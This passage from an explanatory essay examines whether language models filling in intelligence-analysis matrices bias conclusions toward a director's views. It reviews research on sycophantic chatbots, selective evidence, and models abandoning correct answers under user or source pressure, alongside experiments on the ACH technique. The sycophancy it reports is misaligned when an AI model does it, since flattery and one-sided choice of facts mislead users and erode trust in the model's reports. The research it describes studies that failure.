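3. The chatbot supplies a new piece of evidence, d1. An unbiased chatbot would draw it from the process that really produces the evidence. The sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), as if the user's hypothesis were true.
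4. The user takes d1 for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. The new probability of h is p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0), divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses.
5. To find the average result, weight each possible new belief by how often it will occur. The chance of receiving a particular d1 is the sum, over every hypothesis the user might have named, of p(d1 | h\*) × p(h\* | d0). This is the same sum that the user divided by in step 4, so the two cancel and leave p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0).
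6. Add this up over every possible d1. The probabilities p(d1 | h) add up to 1, which leaves p(h | d0), the belief that the user started with.

On average, then, the user learns nothing from the conversation. The same reasoning applies to every later round. With an unbiased chatbot, the cancellation in step 5 doesn't happen, because how often each d1 occurs depends on the truth instead of on the user's beliefs. As evidence accumulates, the user comes to favor the hypothesis that best predicts what happens, and if one of the hypotheses is exactly right, its probability approaches 1.

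The average belief can stay the same even when individual users' beliefs change a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users think an attack has a one-third chance, and that the chatbot can supply either an alarming report or a reassuring one. An alarming report has a probability of 2/3 if an attack is coming and 1/3 if not. A user's belief in an attack rises to 1/2 after an alarming report and falls to 1/5 after a reassuring one. The sycophantic chatbot chooses between the two reports based on what the user has said.

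| Hypothesis the user names | Share of users | Chance of an alarming report | Average belief in an attack afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1/3 | 2/3 | 40% |
| Exercise | 2/3 | 1/3 | 30% |
| All users together | 1 | 4/9 | 33⅓% |

Users who named the attack now think it more likely, those who named the exercise think an attack less likely, and the average estimate has not changed. Although every user reasons correctly from the evidence they receive, if the process goes on long enough, about a third will become almost certain of an attack and the rest almost certain of an exercise, whatever the brigades are doing.

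The user's only mistake is treating the evidence as independent in step 4. A user who knew that the chatbot was sampling from p(d | h\*) would learn nothing from d1. The proof is sound, but it describes the extreme case in which the chatbot always samples from the user's hypothesis and the user never suspects it.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Many people guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers going up by two, and tried sets like 8-10-12. Every "yes" made their guess seem more likely without ruling out the broader rule.

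*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants found the rule with their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right first time had tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fit it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong first time. Later psychologists pointed out that testing examples that fit a guess isn't always a bias, because such an example can still get a "no" if the true rule is narrower than the guess. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule, as it was for many of Wason's participants.

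Batista and Griffiths changed the task so that the chatbot, GPT-5.1, chose the sets of numbers. They told 557 people recruited online to discover a rule with the help of an AI agent. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set, wrote down what they thought the rule was and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. The later sets depended on which of five groups the participant was in.

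| Group | How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a prepared list of random even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | To fit the true rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about numbers, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | To fit both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% |
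| Default chatbot | No instruction except to run the task | 5.9% |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points in the rule-confirming group and 5.4 points in the default group, but fell by 20.6 points in the rule-disconfirming group and 56.8 points in the random group. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in those who saw confirming sets and fell by 15.8 points in those who saw disconfirming sets.

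The effect on confidence is the best-supported result, and it matches the proof. It didn't require any chatbot to lie, since every set in the confirming group fit the true rule. The results on discovery are less clear. Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups, but the one they found, 8.4 against 14.1 percent, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Contradicting a person's guess may not help much if the new example fits a similar wrong guess. If someone thinks the numbers go up by two, the set 2-8-14 rules that out but still suggests evenly spaced numbers. A random set is more likely to rule out several wrong guesses at once.

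The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one by 8.2 percentage points, a difference that was significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance. They also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. But for discovery, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 points as equivalent, a threshold larger than the 8.2-point difference they treat as real. The default chatbot raised confidence and was followed by few discoveries, but the experiment doesn't establish that it behaves just like the confirming one.

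Participants also dropped out unevenly. In the random group, 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming group. People whose guesses kept failing may have given up, which could distort the averages. Uneven dropout probably can't explain the main result on discovery, though. Even if a sixth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent.

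The larger difficulty is that the experiment did not closely resemble intelligence work. The participants were members of the public who earned $1.10 and typically finished in under six minutes. There were three rounds, and everyone saw the same set in the first, so the chatbot chose only two of the sets each person saw. Participants had no training in looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is the main thing ACH teaches. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and has low stakes. They don't know whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for beliefs people already hold firmly.

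They also leave open why the default chatbot behaved as it did. It may have learned in training that people reward agreement, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit the guess. The second explanation would be encouraging for structured analysis, since an ACH prompt is a request for evidence that separates the hypotheses.

Jhaveri and colleagues provide some evidence on this by having eleven models play the Wason game themselves, with a range of hidden rules. Models often tested sets that fit their own guesses, and the more they did so, the less often they found the rule. The study also tried two instructions borrowed from research on people, one to try a set opposite to the last in some respect and the other to track two complementary rules together. These raised the success rate from 42 to 56 percent among models that write out their reasoning before answering,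 but the second instruction made three of the five models that answered at once do worse. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models tested, are now old, but the results suggest that a model can get stuck on an early guess even with no director to please, and that a written procedure can partly correct this.

### Trained analysts and a fixed body of evidence

In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the chatbot kept producing new examples. But an analyst using ACH usually has a file of existing reports, so anyone who looks for a report the model invented could find that it doesn't exist. For the proof to apply here, the model has to select which reports the analyst sees. If it retrieves 40 documents from a file of 40,000, its selection can work much like sampling from the director's hypothesis, even if all 40 are genuine.

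Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this kind of selection. Their ideal user starts with no preference between two possible states of the world and tries to work out which is true. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the opinion the user just voiced. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

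When the chatbot could make up facts and always flattered, half of the users ended up deluded. Limiting it to facts reduced the number but did not remove the effect, so accurate citations do not protect against the selective use of facts. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users ended up deluded than with an impartial chatbot.

The simulations also bear on training. Chandra and colleagues gave some simulated users full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot works, leaving them to estimate only how often it flattered them. These users went wrong much less often, and very frequent flattery stopped working because they noticed it. But moderate flattery still misled some of them. A chatbot limited to true facts misled these informed users more than one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. In a similar result from economics,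 a prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can raise a judge's conviction rate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

Unlike these simulated users, an analyst can open the file. If it contains 40 reports and the matrix includes all of them, the model has nothing to select and this part of the argument no longer applies. The director's framing can then affect the matrix only through the rating of each item, as in the brigades example. Neither the proof nor the simulations cover this, because both assume that the user knows how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis and is wrong only about how the chatbot chose it. When a model fills in an ACH matrix, it supplies those likelihoods itself.

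The study closest to this situation is *Intelligence Without Integrity*, which gave fourteen models the same simulated hospital data and varied only the cues about which result was wanted. It defines integrity as letting the evidence alone decide the conclusion, and finds that the models most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most in response to the cues. One possible reason is that a capable analyst sees more defensible ways to handle the same data, and so has more room to choose one that favors the wanted result. Similarly, in the brigades example, it takes some military knowledge to see why unchanged leave rosters might be consistent with an attack. Better judgment could also reduce the influence of such cues, by helping a model recognize that the director's hopes are irrelevant.

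For trained analysts with a fixed file, then, the argument depends on several conditions:

- **The model knows what the director expects.** It could learn this from the prompt, from the wording of the hypotheses or from earlier drafts in the same conversation. A model that sees only neutral hypotheses and one report at a time has much less to go on.
- **The marks leave room for judgment.** Whether the army has called up its reservists is a matter of fact. Whether an attacker would need to call them up is open to argument, and that is the question the mark answers.
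- **The changes lean the same way.** Random errors partly cancel, and a second run will reveal many of them. Marks that all lean toward the director can come out the same on every run, so that repetition makes them look more reliable.
- **The analyst doesn't form a separate view first.** Someone who rates the evidence before seeing the model's marks can compare the two. Someone who reviews a finished matrix has to find a reason to object to each mark, and the model has already supplied a reason for keeping it.

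Training should help most with the last of these, but probably not enough by itself. In the Anthropic experiment, expert data analysts usually went along with their AI agents' preferences. But those agents were advancing their own preferences rather than repeating the experts', so the experiment shows how much an assistant can influence a specialist but leaves open whether it would lead them back to their original view.

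The argument also needs a comparison with human analysts. Chandra and colleagues point out that subordinates have always told powerful superiors what they wanted to hear. An analyst who fills in the matrix usually knows what the director expects, and their career may depend on the director's good opinion. If analysts' marks favor the director's view just as much as a model's do, replacing the analyst with a model makes the matrix cheaper without biasing it further. The case against the model has to be that its marks favor the director's view more than an employee's would, or that colleagues find them harder to challenge.

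## The view that the techniques were weak before language models

Some researchers think the argument over language models overlooks the older problem that the techniques themselves may not work. The psychologist David Mandel of Canada's defense research agency, Mandeep Dhami of Middlesex University, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Welton Chang and their colleagues argue that intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques with very little testing. In their experiments, analysts who used ACH judged no more accurately than those who used no technique. If they are right, a model could fill in the matrix without any bias toward the director and still not improve the judgment.

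### Adoption without much testing

Heuer and his later co-author, Randolph Pherson, defended the techniques by appealing to face validity. They reasoned that a technique is probably useful if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to reduce it. In an August 2010 online discussion among intelligence educators, Heuer asked whether common sense wasn't enough to show that ACH would generally improve analysis. He said he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that didn't copy exactly how the agencies used ACH.

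The agencies weren't running such experiments either. According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test the techniques systematically. In their own interviews in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the US government's 2009 primer nonetheless says ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, without citing evidence.

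The early experiments gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe two published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no intelligence background. Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 techniques nevertheless judged ACH effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that verdict because most of the studies had very few participants, lacked a proper control group or did not measure accuracy.

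Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made the general case against the techniques in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018). One of their objections is that agencies worry about bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and neglect noise, which scatters them at random. Splitting a judgment into many small steps can add noise, because each step requires a separate decision. ACH, for example, requires analysts to judge whether an item of evidence is "consistent" with a hypothesis but doesn't define the word. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that different analysts may take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or how well the two seem to match.

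The critics also object that many biases have an opposite, so training that warns analysts only against overconfidence will make underconfident analysts worse. This is a real possibility, since a study of strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident overall.

### Where ACH departs from Bayes' rule

The ACH count can favor the wrong hypothesis even when every mark in the matrix is reasonable. In an invented example, fire has destroyed a chemical plant, and an analyst is weighing sabotage (H1) against an accident (H2). The percentages are the chance of seeing each item of evidence if each hypothesis were true.

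| Evidence | If sabotage | If accident | Likelihood ratio | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators found no trace of an incendiary device | 8% | 80% | 0.1 | Sabotage |
| The camera at the gate was off | 20% | 10% | 2 | Accident |
| The owner had received a threat that month | 30% | 15% | 2 | Accident |

One item counts against sabotage and two against an accident, so ACH favors sabotage. Bayes' rule, applied as in the brigades example with even starting odds and independent items, gives a different answer:

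1 × 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4

Odds of 0.4 to 1 give sabotage a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, so an accident, at 71 percent, is much more likely. Counting the items gave the wrong answer because it gave the missing device the same weight as the camera. An item that favors an accident 10 to 1 should outweigh three that each favor sabotage 2 to 1, since 2 × 2 × 2 is 8.

Later versions of ACH let analysts mark an item as highly inconsistent, which scores −2 instead of −1. In the example, sabotage would then score −2 for the missing device and an accident would score −1 for each of the other items, so the two explanations would tie. An analyst who follows Heuer's advice not to let the matrix determine the conclusion may well reach the right answer, but would do so by overruling the count.

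ACH also has no step for base rates. If only one in ten fires at such plants is sabotage, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the probability of sabotage falls to about 4 percent, but the ACH count stays the same.

Evidence in favor of a hypothesis also adds nothing to its score. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Four are rated "highly consistent" with hypothesis A and one "highly inconsistent". For hypothesis B, three are neutral, one is "consistent" and one is "inconsistent". ACH ranks B higher, with a score of −1 against −2, although almost nothing supports it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this scoring rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But an intelligence question usually concerns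 a particular case, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, and one contrary report rarely settles it.

The scoring scale creates a further problem. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. They differ only in how strong an item must be to score −2.

| Analyst | Score for A | Score for B | Hypothesis that ACH prefers |
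|---|---|---|---|
| X, who gives −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| Y, who is in between | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| Z, who rarely gives −2 | −5 | −3 | B |

(The paper mistakenly swaps the results for X and Z, but the argument holds either way.) Three people who agree about the evidence would report three different conclusions, and they would appear to disagree about the facts.

In the fire example, ACH ranks the hypotheses wrongly. This is a failure even if, as its defenders can reply, ACH was only meant to rank hypotheses and never to produce exact probabilities. Bayes' rule has its own practical weakness, since it requires probabilities that nobody knows in most intelligence work.

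### The experiment with 50 British analysts

To see whether these flaws matter in practice, Mandel and colleagues tested 50 analysts taking a training course at a British intelligence organization. On average, the analysts were 28 years old and had been in the job for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned half to take a half-day ACH class and then use ACH on the task. The other half did the task however they liked and took the class afterward.

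The task concerned a man captured in an invented region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. Analysts had to judge the probability that he belonged to each tribe. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were among its members, such as being under 40 or speaking a particular language. They also knew which of these features the man had. To keep analysts from suspecting deception, the instructions said he had taken a truth serum. The table gives the correct probabilities, assuming that the features are independent within each tribe. Its middle column uses the same data without the population shares.

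| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the 12 features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

Neither group did well. The four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 154 percent in the control group and 177 percent in the ACH group. Individual estimates missed the correct figures by an average of 21 percentage points in the control group and 26 in the ACH group. Random numbers would have missed by an average of 33 points. By this measure, a randomly chosen ACH analyst had a 62 percent chance of doing worse than a randomly chosen control analyst.

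These figures give good reason to doubt that ACH helps much on such a task, but they don't show that it makes analysts worse. A difference in accuracy this large would occur about one time in seven even if ACH had no effect. The difference also nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, so the ACH group's disadvantage came mostly from setting all four probabilities too high, not from choosing the wrong tribe. The two groups ranked the tribes about equally badly, and both conveyed so little about which tribe was likelier that the experiment had limited power to detect a difference between them.

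ACH did make analysts much better at judging which features were useful for identifying the tribe. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) But analysts who rated the features better were more accurate about the tribe only in the control group. Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working across the rows draws attention to the value of each item, and that the crude count at the end then wastes what the analyst has learned.

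Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the notes that the same 50 analysts wrote as they worked. Some totals below are smaller than 25 because a few analysts in the control group didn't write enough to classify.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 features | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
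| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH analysts were more likely to consider every feature, take account of how well each one distinguished between the tribes, and test their assumptions. But they were less likely to reach a conclusion consistent with their own analysis, and few used the population shares. The features alone point to the Acanda, who make up only 5 percent of the population, so an analyst who weighed every feature perfectly but left out the population shares would have named the wrong tribe.

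Most of the ACH group also broke the technique's central rule, which is to judge each hypothesis solely by the evidence against it. Only 5 of the 25 followed the rule, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. This was probably sensible, since it used information that ACH discards. Agencies depart from the procedure too. In the UK defense intelligence manual's version of ACH, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up the scores.

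The control group also had some structure. Its instructions were to give the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, the most diagnostic evidence and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Fourteen of its 25 members drew a matrix in the ACH layout without being told to. The experiment therefore compared the full procedure with short instructions that already contained some of its best ideas, and the control group did about as well.

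### Tests with uncertain evidence

Karvetski and Mandel addressed a possible objection to the tribe experiment, that real evidence doesn't come as exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and asked them how likely it was that each of six suspects in graffiti cases was a gang member or an independent street artist. For each suspect, participants saw the result of a background check, which described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and the opinions of two informants. Each informant was rated with a code from a system used in NATO. The ratings ranged from a completely reliable source with completely credible information to a source whose reliability nobody could judge.

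Before seeing the cases, participants translated each phrase and code into a number, which made it possible to calculate what each person should have concluded by their own standards. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use an online version of ACH and gave the rest no technique.

ACH did not improve results on any of the tests. In both groups, the probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 100 percent and stayed much closer to 50–50 than the participants' own numbers justified. The six cases also included three mirrored pairs, in which the evidence was the same but pointed the opposite way. Someone who gives a gang member a 70 percent probability in one case should give a street artist 70 percent in the other. Participants' two answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference between the groups on the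 borderline of statistical significance.

The ACH group also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. If a participant considers an informant no better than a coin toss, the informant's claim should count equally for both hypotheses. Instead, such claims moved the ACH scores toward whatever the informant had said, about a third as far as claims the participant considered certain.

The participants were members of the public, and the cases had no true answer, so the experiment tested whether people reasoned consistently, not whether they were right. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may harm the best analysts most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, and may help the weakest. Nobody has tested this on analysts. The language models in *Before the Action* showed little sign of this pattern.

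Other experiments found little or no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel cite work by Martha Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In another study they cite, people using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as two pieces of evidence. This matters in intelligence work, where several reports may come from the same source. In a Dutch-led experiment with 191 law students, both the ACH group and a group that had only read about bias looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect. The two groups ended with similar views of the suspect's guilt.

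Researchers later tested the layout of the matrix on its own, with 161 students and staff at a British university. Some participants saw the ACH layout, with hypotheses across the top, while others saw hypotheses down the side or read the same information as text. Each participant had to choose between two hypotheses, one of which looked better only to someone who ignored the evidence against it. People who saw the hypotheses down the side were less likely to make that mistake, but people who saw the ACH layout were not.

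In a companion experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked with the ACH layout but were not told to use ACH's counting rule. About 66 percent weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. This split challenges the assumption behind ACH that analysts left to themselves will mostly look for support for a favorite hypothesis. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone. That comparison is rough because the contrary-evidence group had only nine people.

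### Correcting judgments after the analysis

Mandel and colleagues argue that agencies can let analysts make their judgments and then correct the numbers. This is their answer to the common defense that an imperfect technique is better than doing nothing. They tested two such correction methods on data from the tribe experiment.

The first is a form of recalibration, which means adjusting probabilities to remove a known error. The four probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so if they don't, a program finds the nearest set that does. Suppose an analyst gives the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, a total of 120. The program takes 5 points off each, leaving 15, 25, 35 and 25. The adjustment requires no new evidence and no knowledge of the right answer. It reduced the average error across both groups from 23 percentage points to 15. Dividing each number by the total reduced it slightly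 more, to 13.

The second method is aggregation, or averaging the judgments of several people. Averaging the corrected estimates of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61 percent below its original level. Most of this gain came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent did not reduce the error further.

The 61 percent needs context, because simple guesses would also have been fairly accurate. Answering 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by only about 13 points, and copying the population shares by about 10. The average of 50 trained analysts was therefore hardly closer to the correct probabilities than the population shares in their instructions. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because extreme answers cancel out. But unlike averaging random numbers,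 averaging the analysts' judgments also improved the ranking of the tribes, so the group did know something about the answer that was hard to see in any one person's estimates.

An agency can also recalibrate forecasts using its analysts' record. If events that a team rates at 70 percent happen 85 percent of the time, the agency can report the team's next 70 percent estimate as closer to 85. Mandel and Alan Barnes showed that such an adjustment would have removed much of the underconfidence in real Canadian intelligence forecasts. However, an agency must track how often forecasted events happen to do this, and the US agencies' evaluation programs don't try to measure accuracy.

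Some evidence for aggregation comes from inside the US intelligence community. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared forecasts from a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on the outcome of events, with forecasts on the same questions from conventional analysis. The market was substantially more accurate. The reason is less clear, because conventional reports also combine several people's views and the two processes differed in other ways.

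Some specialists would keep the techniques and add forecasting methods. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that aligning the two would improve analysts' judgments about the future.

### What the techniques may still be good for

The case for the techniques doesn't depend entirely on accuracy. Artner and colleagues compared a small sample of finished intelligence products that used structured techniques with others that didn't. The minority that used them generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. That breadth is valuable to a policymaker who has to prepare for several futures. The tribe and graffiti experiments couldn't measure breadth because they supplied the hypotheses in advance. Dhami and colleagues describe earlier work with 27 junior engineers that did count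 the hypotheses people came up with, and in which ACH did not consistently beat two other techniques.

The comparison can't show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts chose when to use them, and an analyst with more time or a more open question may be more likely both to use a technique and to discuss several outcomes. Artner and colleagues present the review as a pilot and note that the products didn't always make the technique's logic clear. Almost everyone they interviewed said that many analysts consider the techniques too slow, especially for reports on short deadlines. Supporters reply that using them early can save time later, when colleagues have to agree on the text.

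Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the discipline would be worthwhile even if the gain in accuracy were modest, because it reduces the risk of a catastrophic mistake. A structured assessment also leaves a record that reviewers can check once the outcome is known, and forecasters need this kind of feedback to improve. The part of the argument about the record is sound, since a reviewer who finds that a 2002 assessment gave no weight to a certain report learns something whether or not the matrix helped at the time.

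But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Anyone auditing those nine cases would have studied reasoning that the analyst had set aside. Agencies could reduce this problem by requiring analysts to explain any departure from the matrix. A reviewer would probably learn more from those explanations than from the count in the matrix.

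### Laboratory tasks and real casework

The task about an invented tribe took a few minutes or hours, whereas analysts can spend months on a foreign weapons program. Analysts also have to think of the hypotheses, decide which reports to trust and notice what is missing. They often work in teams, and an adversary may be trying to fool them. The tribe task removed all these difficulties, including deception, one of Heuer's main concerns, so it couldn't test the parts of ACH that deal with them.

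Dhami and colleagues accept that the task was artificial but argue that ACH should have found it easy. The task included all the hypotheses, and the evidence was complete and exact. They see no reason why a method that fails under these conditions would succeed with vague and contradictory reports.

This reply is persuasive about the counting rule, which doesn't get any better when the evidence is vague, but less so about the procedure as a whole. A task with exact percentages favors people who use them, and ACH discards most of that information. Such numbers rarely exist in real cases, so ACH has less to discard. An analyst who has already settled on one explanation may also benefit from having to write down three others. The experiment couldn't show this benefit because all but two of the 50 analysts identified every tribe. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on ACH to combine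 evidence, but they provide much less evidence about its value for widening the search for explanations.

### What a model can and can't repair

Some of the faults in these experiments were human lapses. Analysts skipped steps, applied their own scoring rules unevenly and wrote conclusions that contradicted their matrices. A language model can complete every step without getting tired, and ordinary software can add up the scores. If ACH failed to help mainly because of these lapses, automating it might make it useful.

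The tribe data suggest that a program could apply ACH without error and still fail to identify the right answer. Suppose the program marks a feature as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members would match the captured man on it. This rule gives five inconsistent features each for the Acanda, the Bango and the Conda, and seven for the Dengo. The Conda, the right answer, tie with the two least likely tribes, and the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, come last. Giving double weight to the most inconsistent features doesn't break the tie. If the program marks a feature only when a quarter or fewer would match, all four tribes tie. Other rules could give other results, but ACH doesn't specify which one to use.

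Following a weak procedure exactly doesn't fix it, and may make its weakness harder to notice. Nineteen of the 25 analysts using ACH departed from its instructions by also counting supporting evidence, which improved on the method. A model that followed the instructions exactly would lose that improvement and produce a tidier matrix.

Automation would be better used to replace the count. A model could estimate how likely each item is under each hypothesis, and software could combine these estimates with a base rate by Bayes' rule and make the results add up to 100 percent. This would correct the arithmetic in the fire example, but it would also make the conclusion depend more directly on the model's estimates. In the invented case of the three brigades, changing two ratios reversed the conclusion even though every step of the calculation was correct.

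The experiments also change what counts as a fair test of a language model. Supporters tend to compare a fast machine-made matrix with a slow handmade one, or with no structured analysis. If the handmade matrix adds little accuracy, matching it is a low standard. A more demanding test would compare the model's judgment with the average judgment of three analysts who each spent the same half hour on the question without a structured technique.

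## Whether models adopt the director's beliefs

Correcting ACH's arithmetic won't help much if the model has already adjusted its likelihoods to fit what the director believes. Many researchers have shown that models defer to users on factual questions, but they disagree about why. The reason matters to a director because directors can't avoid having opinions but can choose how to present them.

### Two explanations of sycophancy

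The usual explanation is that training favors answers that users approve of. Developers adjust a chatbot using people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. Training on those ratings therefore rewards agreement, even with a user who is wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different account. Models routinely revise their answers based on the prompt, which is why they can work with documents they weren't trained on. A user's opinion is also part of the prompt, and the model gives it too much weight. If so, models should also give too much weight to other people's claims, especially when those claims look better supported.

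They judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is correct, because a model can be wrong despite good evidence or right by guessing. A reviewer has to judge the cells of an ACH matrix the same way, because nobody knows yet whether the attack will happen.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible. Depending on the version, the endorsement came from the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool that the model itself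 had called.

Models gave up correct answers for every kind of source. They followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and the user more often than a friend or stranger with no credentials, so being the user does have some effect. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time).

The lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models were nearly as likely to change their answer when the user reported the tool's result instead. The apparent quality of the evidence seems to matter more than how the model receives it.

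In another version, the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed a different one. The researchers repeated each question with the two answers swapped, so that neither side always had the more plausible one. When models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that looked more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. Mainly sycophantic models would have sided more often with the user.

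### Whether it matters who sees the answer

A model might go along with a user's false belief because the user will read its answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The false belief had about the same effect in both.

The models could have ignored these instructions, so the researchers tested whether they understood the two conditions and could act on them. They gave the models a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response, and also asked them directly who would see the answer.

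The result is evidence against the idea that models tailor their factual answers to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence about why models defer to what they are told. Both conditions stated that only correctness would affect the score, which may have made the models less inclined to seek approval. Human ratings during training could also have taught models a general habit of deferring, which would persist when no human is present. Telling a model that only a neutral reviewer will read the matrix probably won't stop it from adopting the director's beliefs.

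### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5

The researchers then added questions that the models had initially answered wrongly, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These questions made up half of the set, so a model that rejected every suggestion would also reject many correct ones.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
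| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were correct, and both models made many mistakes in judging those from a credible source. Out of every 100 such suggestions, Opus 5 accepted 27, so it rejected at least 23 correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98, at least 48 of which were wrong, on questions it had answered correctly by itself. Opus 5 looks much better if judged only by the user column, which leaves out these mistakes.

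Sonnet 5 also distinguished more between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5. Opus 5, which looked less sycophantic, was therefore also less responsive to source quality. In an ACH exercise, a model like Opus 5 might not adopt the director's hunch, but it might also fail to update on a reliable new report that contradicts its first matrix. A model like Sonnet 5 would probably update on the report, but it would also adopt the hunch.

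Part of the difference may come from how confident each model is in its first answer, since a more confident model is less likely to change its answer, no matter who is speaking. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions given to a single model.

### The cost of making models less deferential

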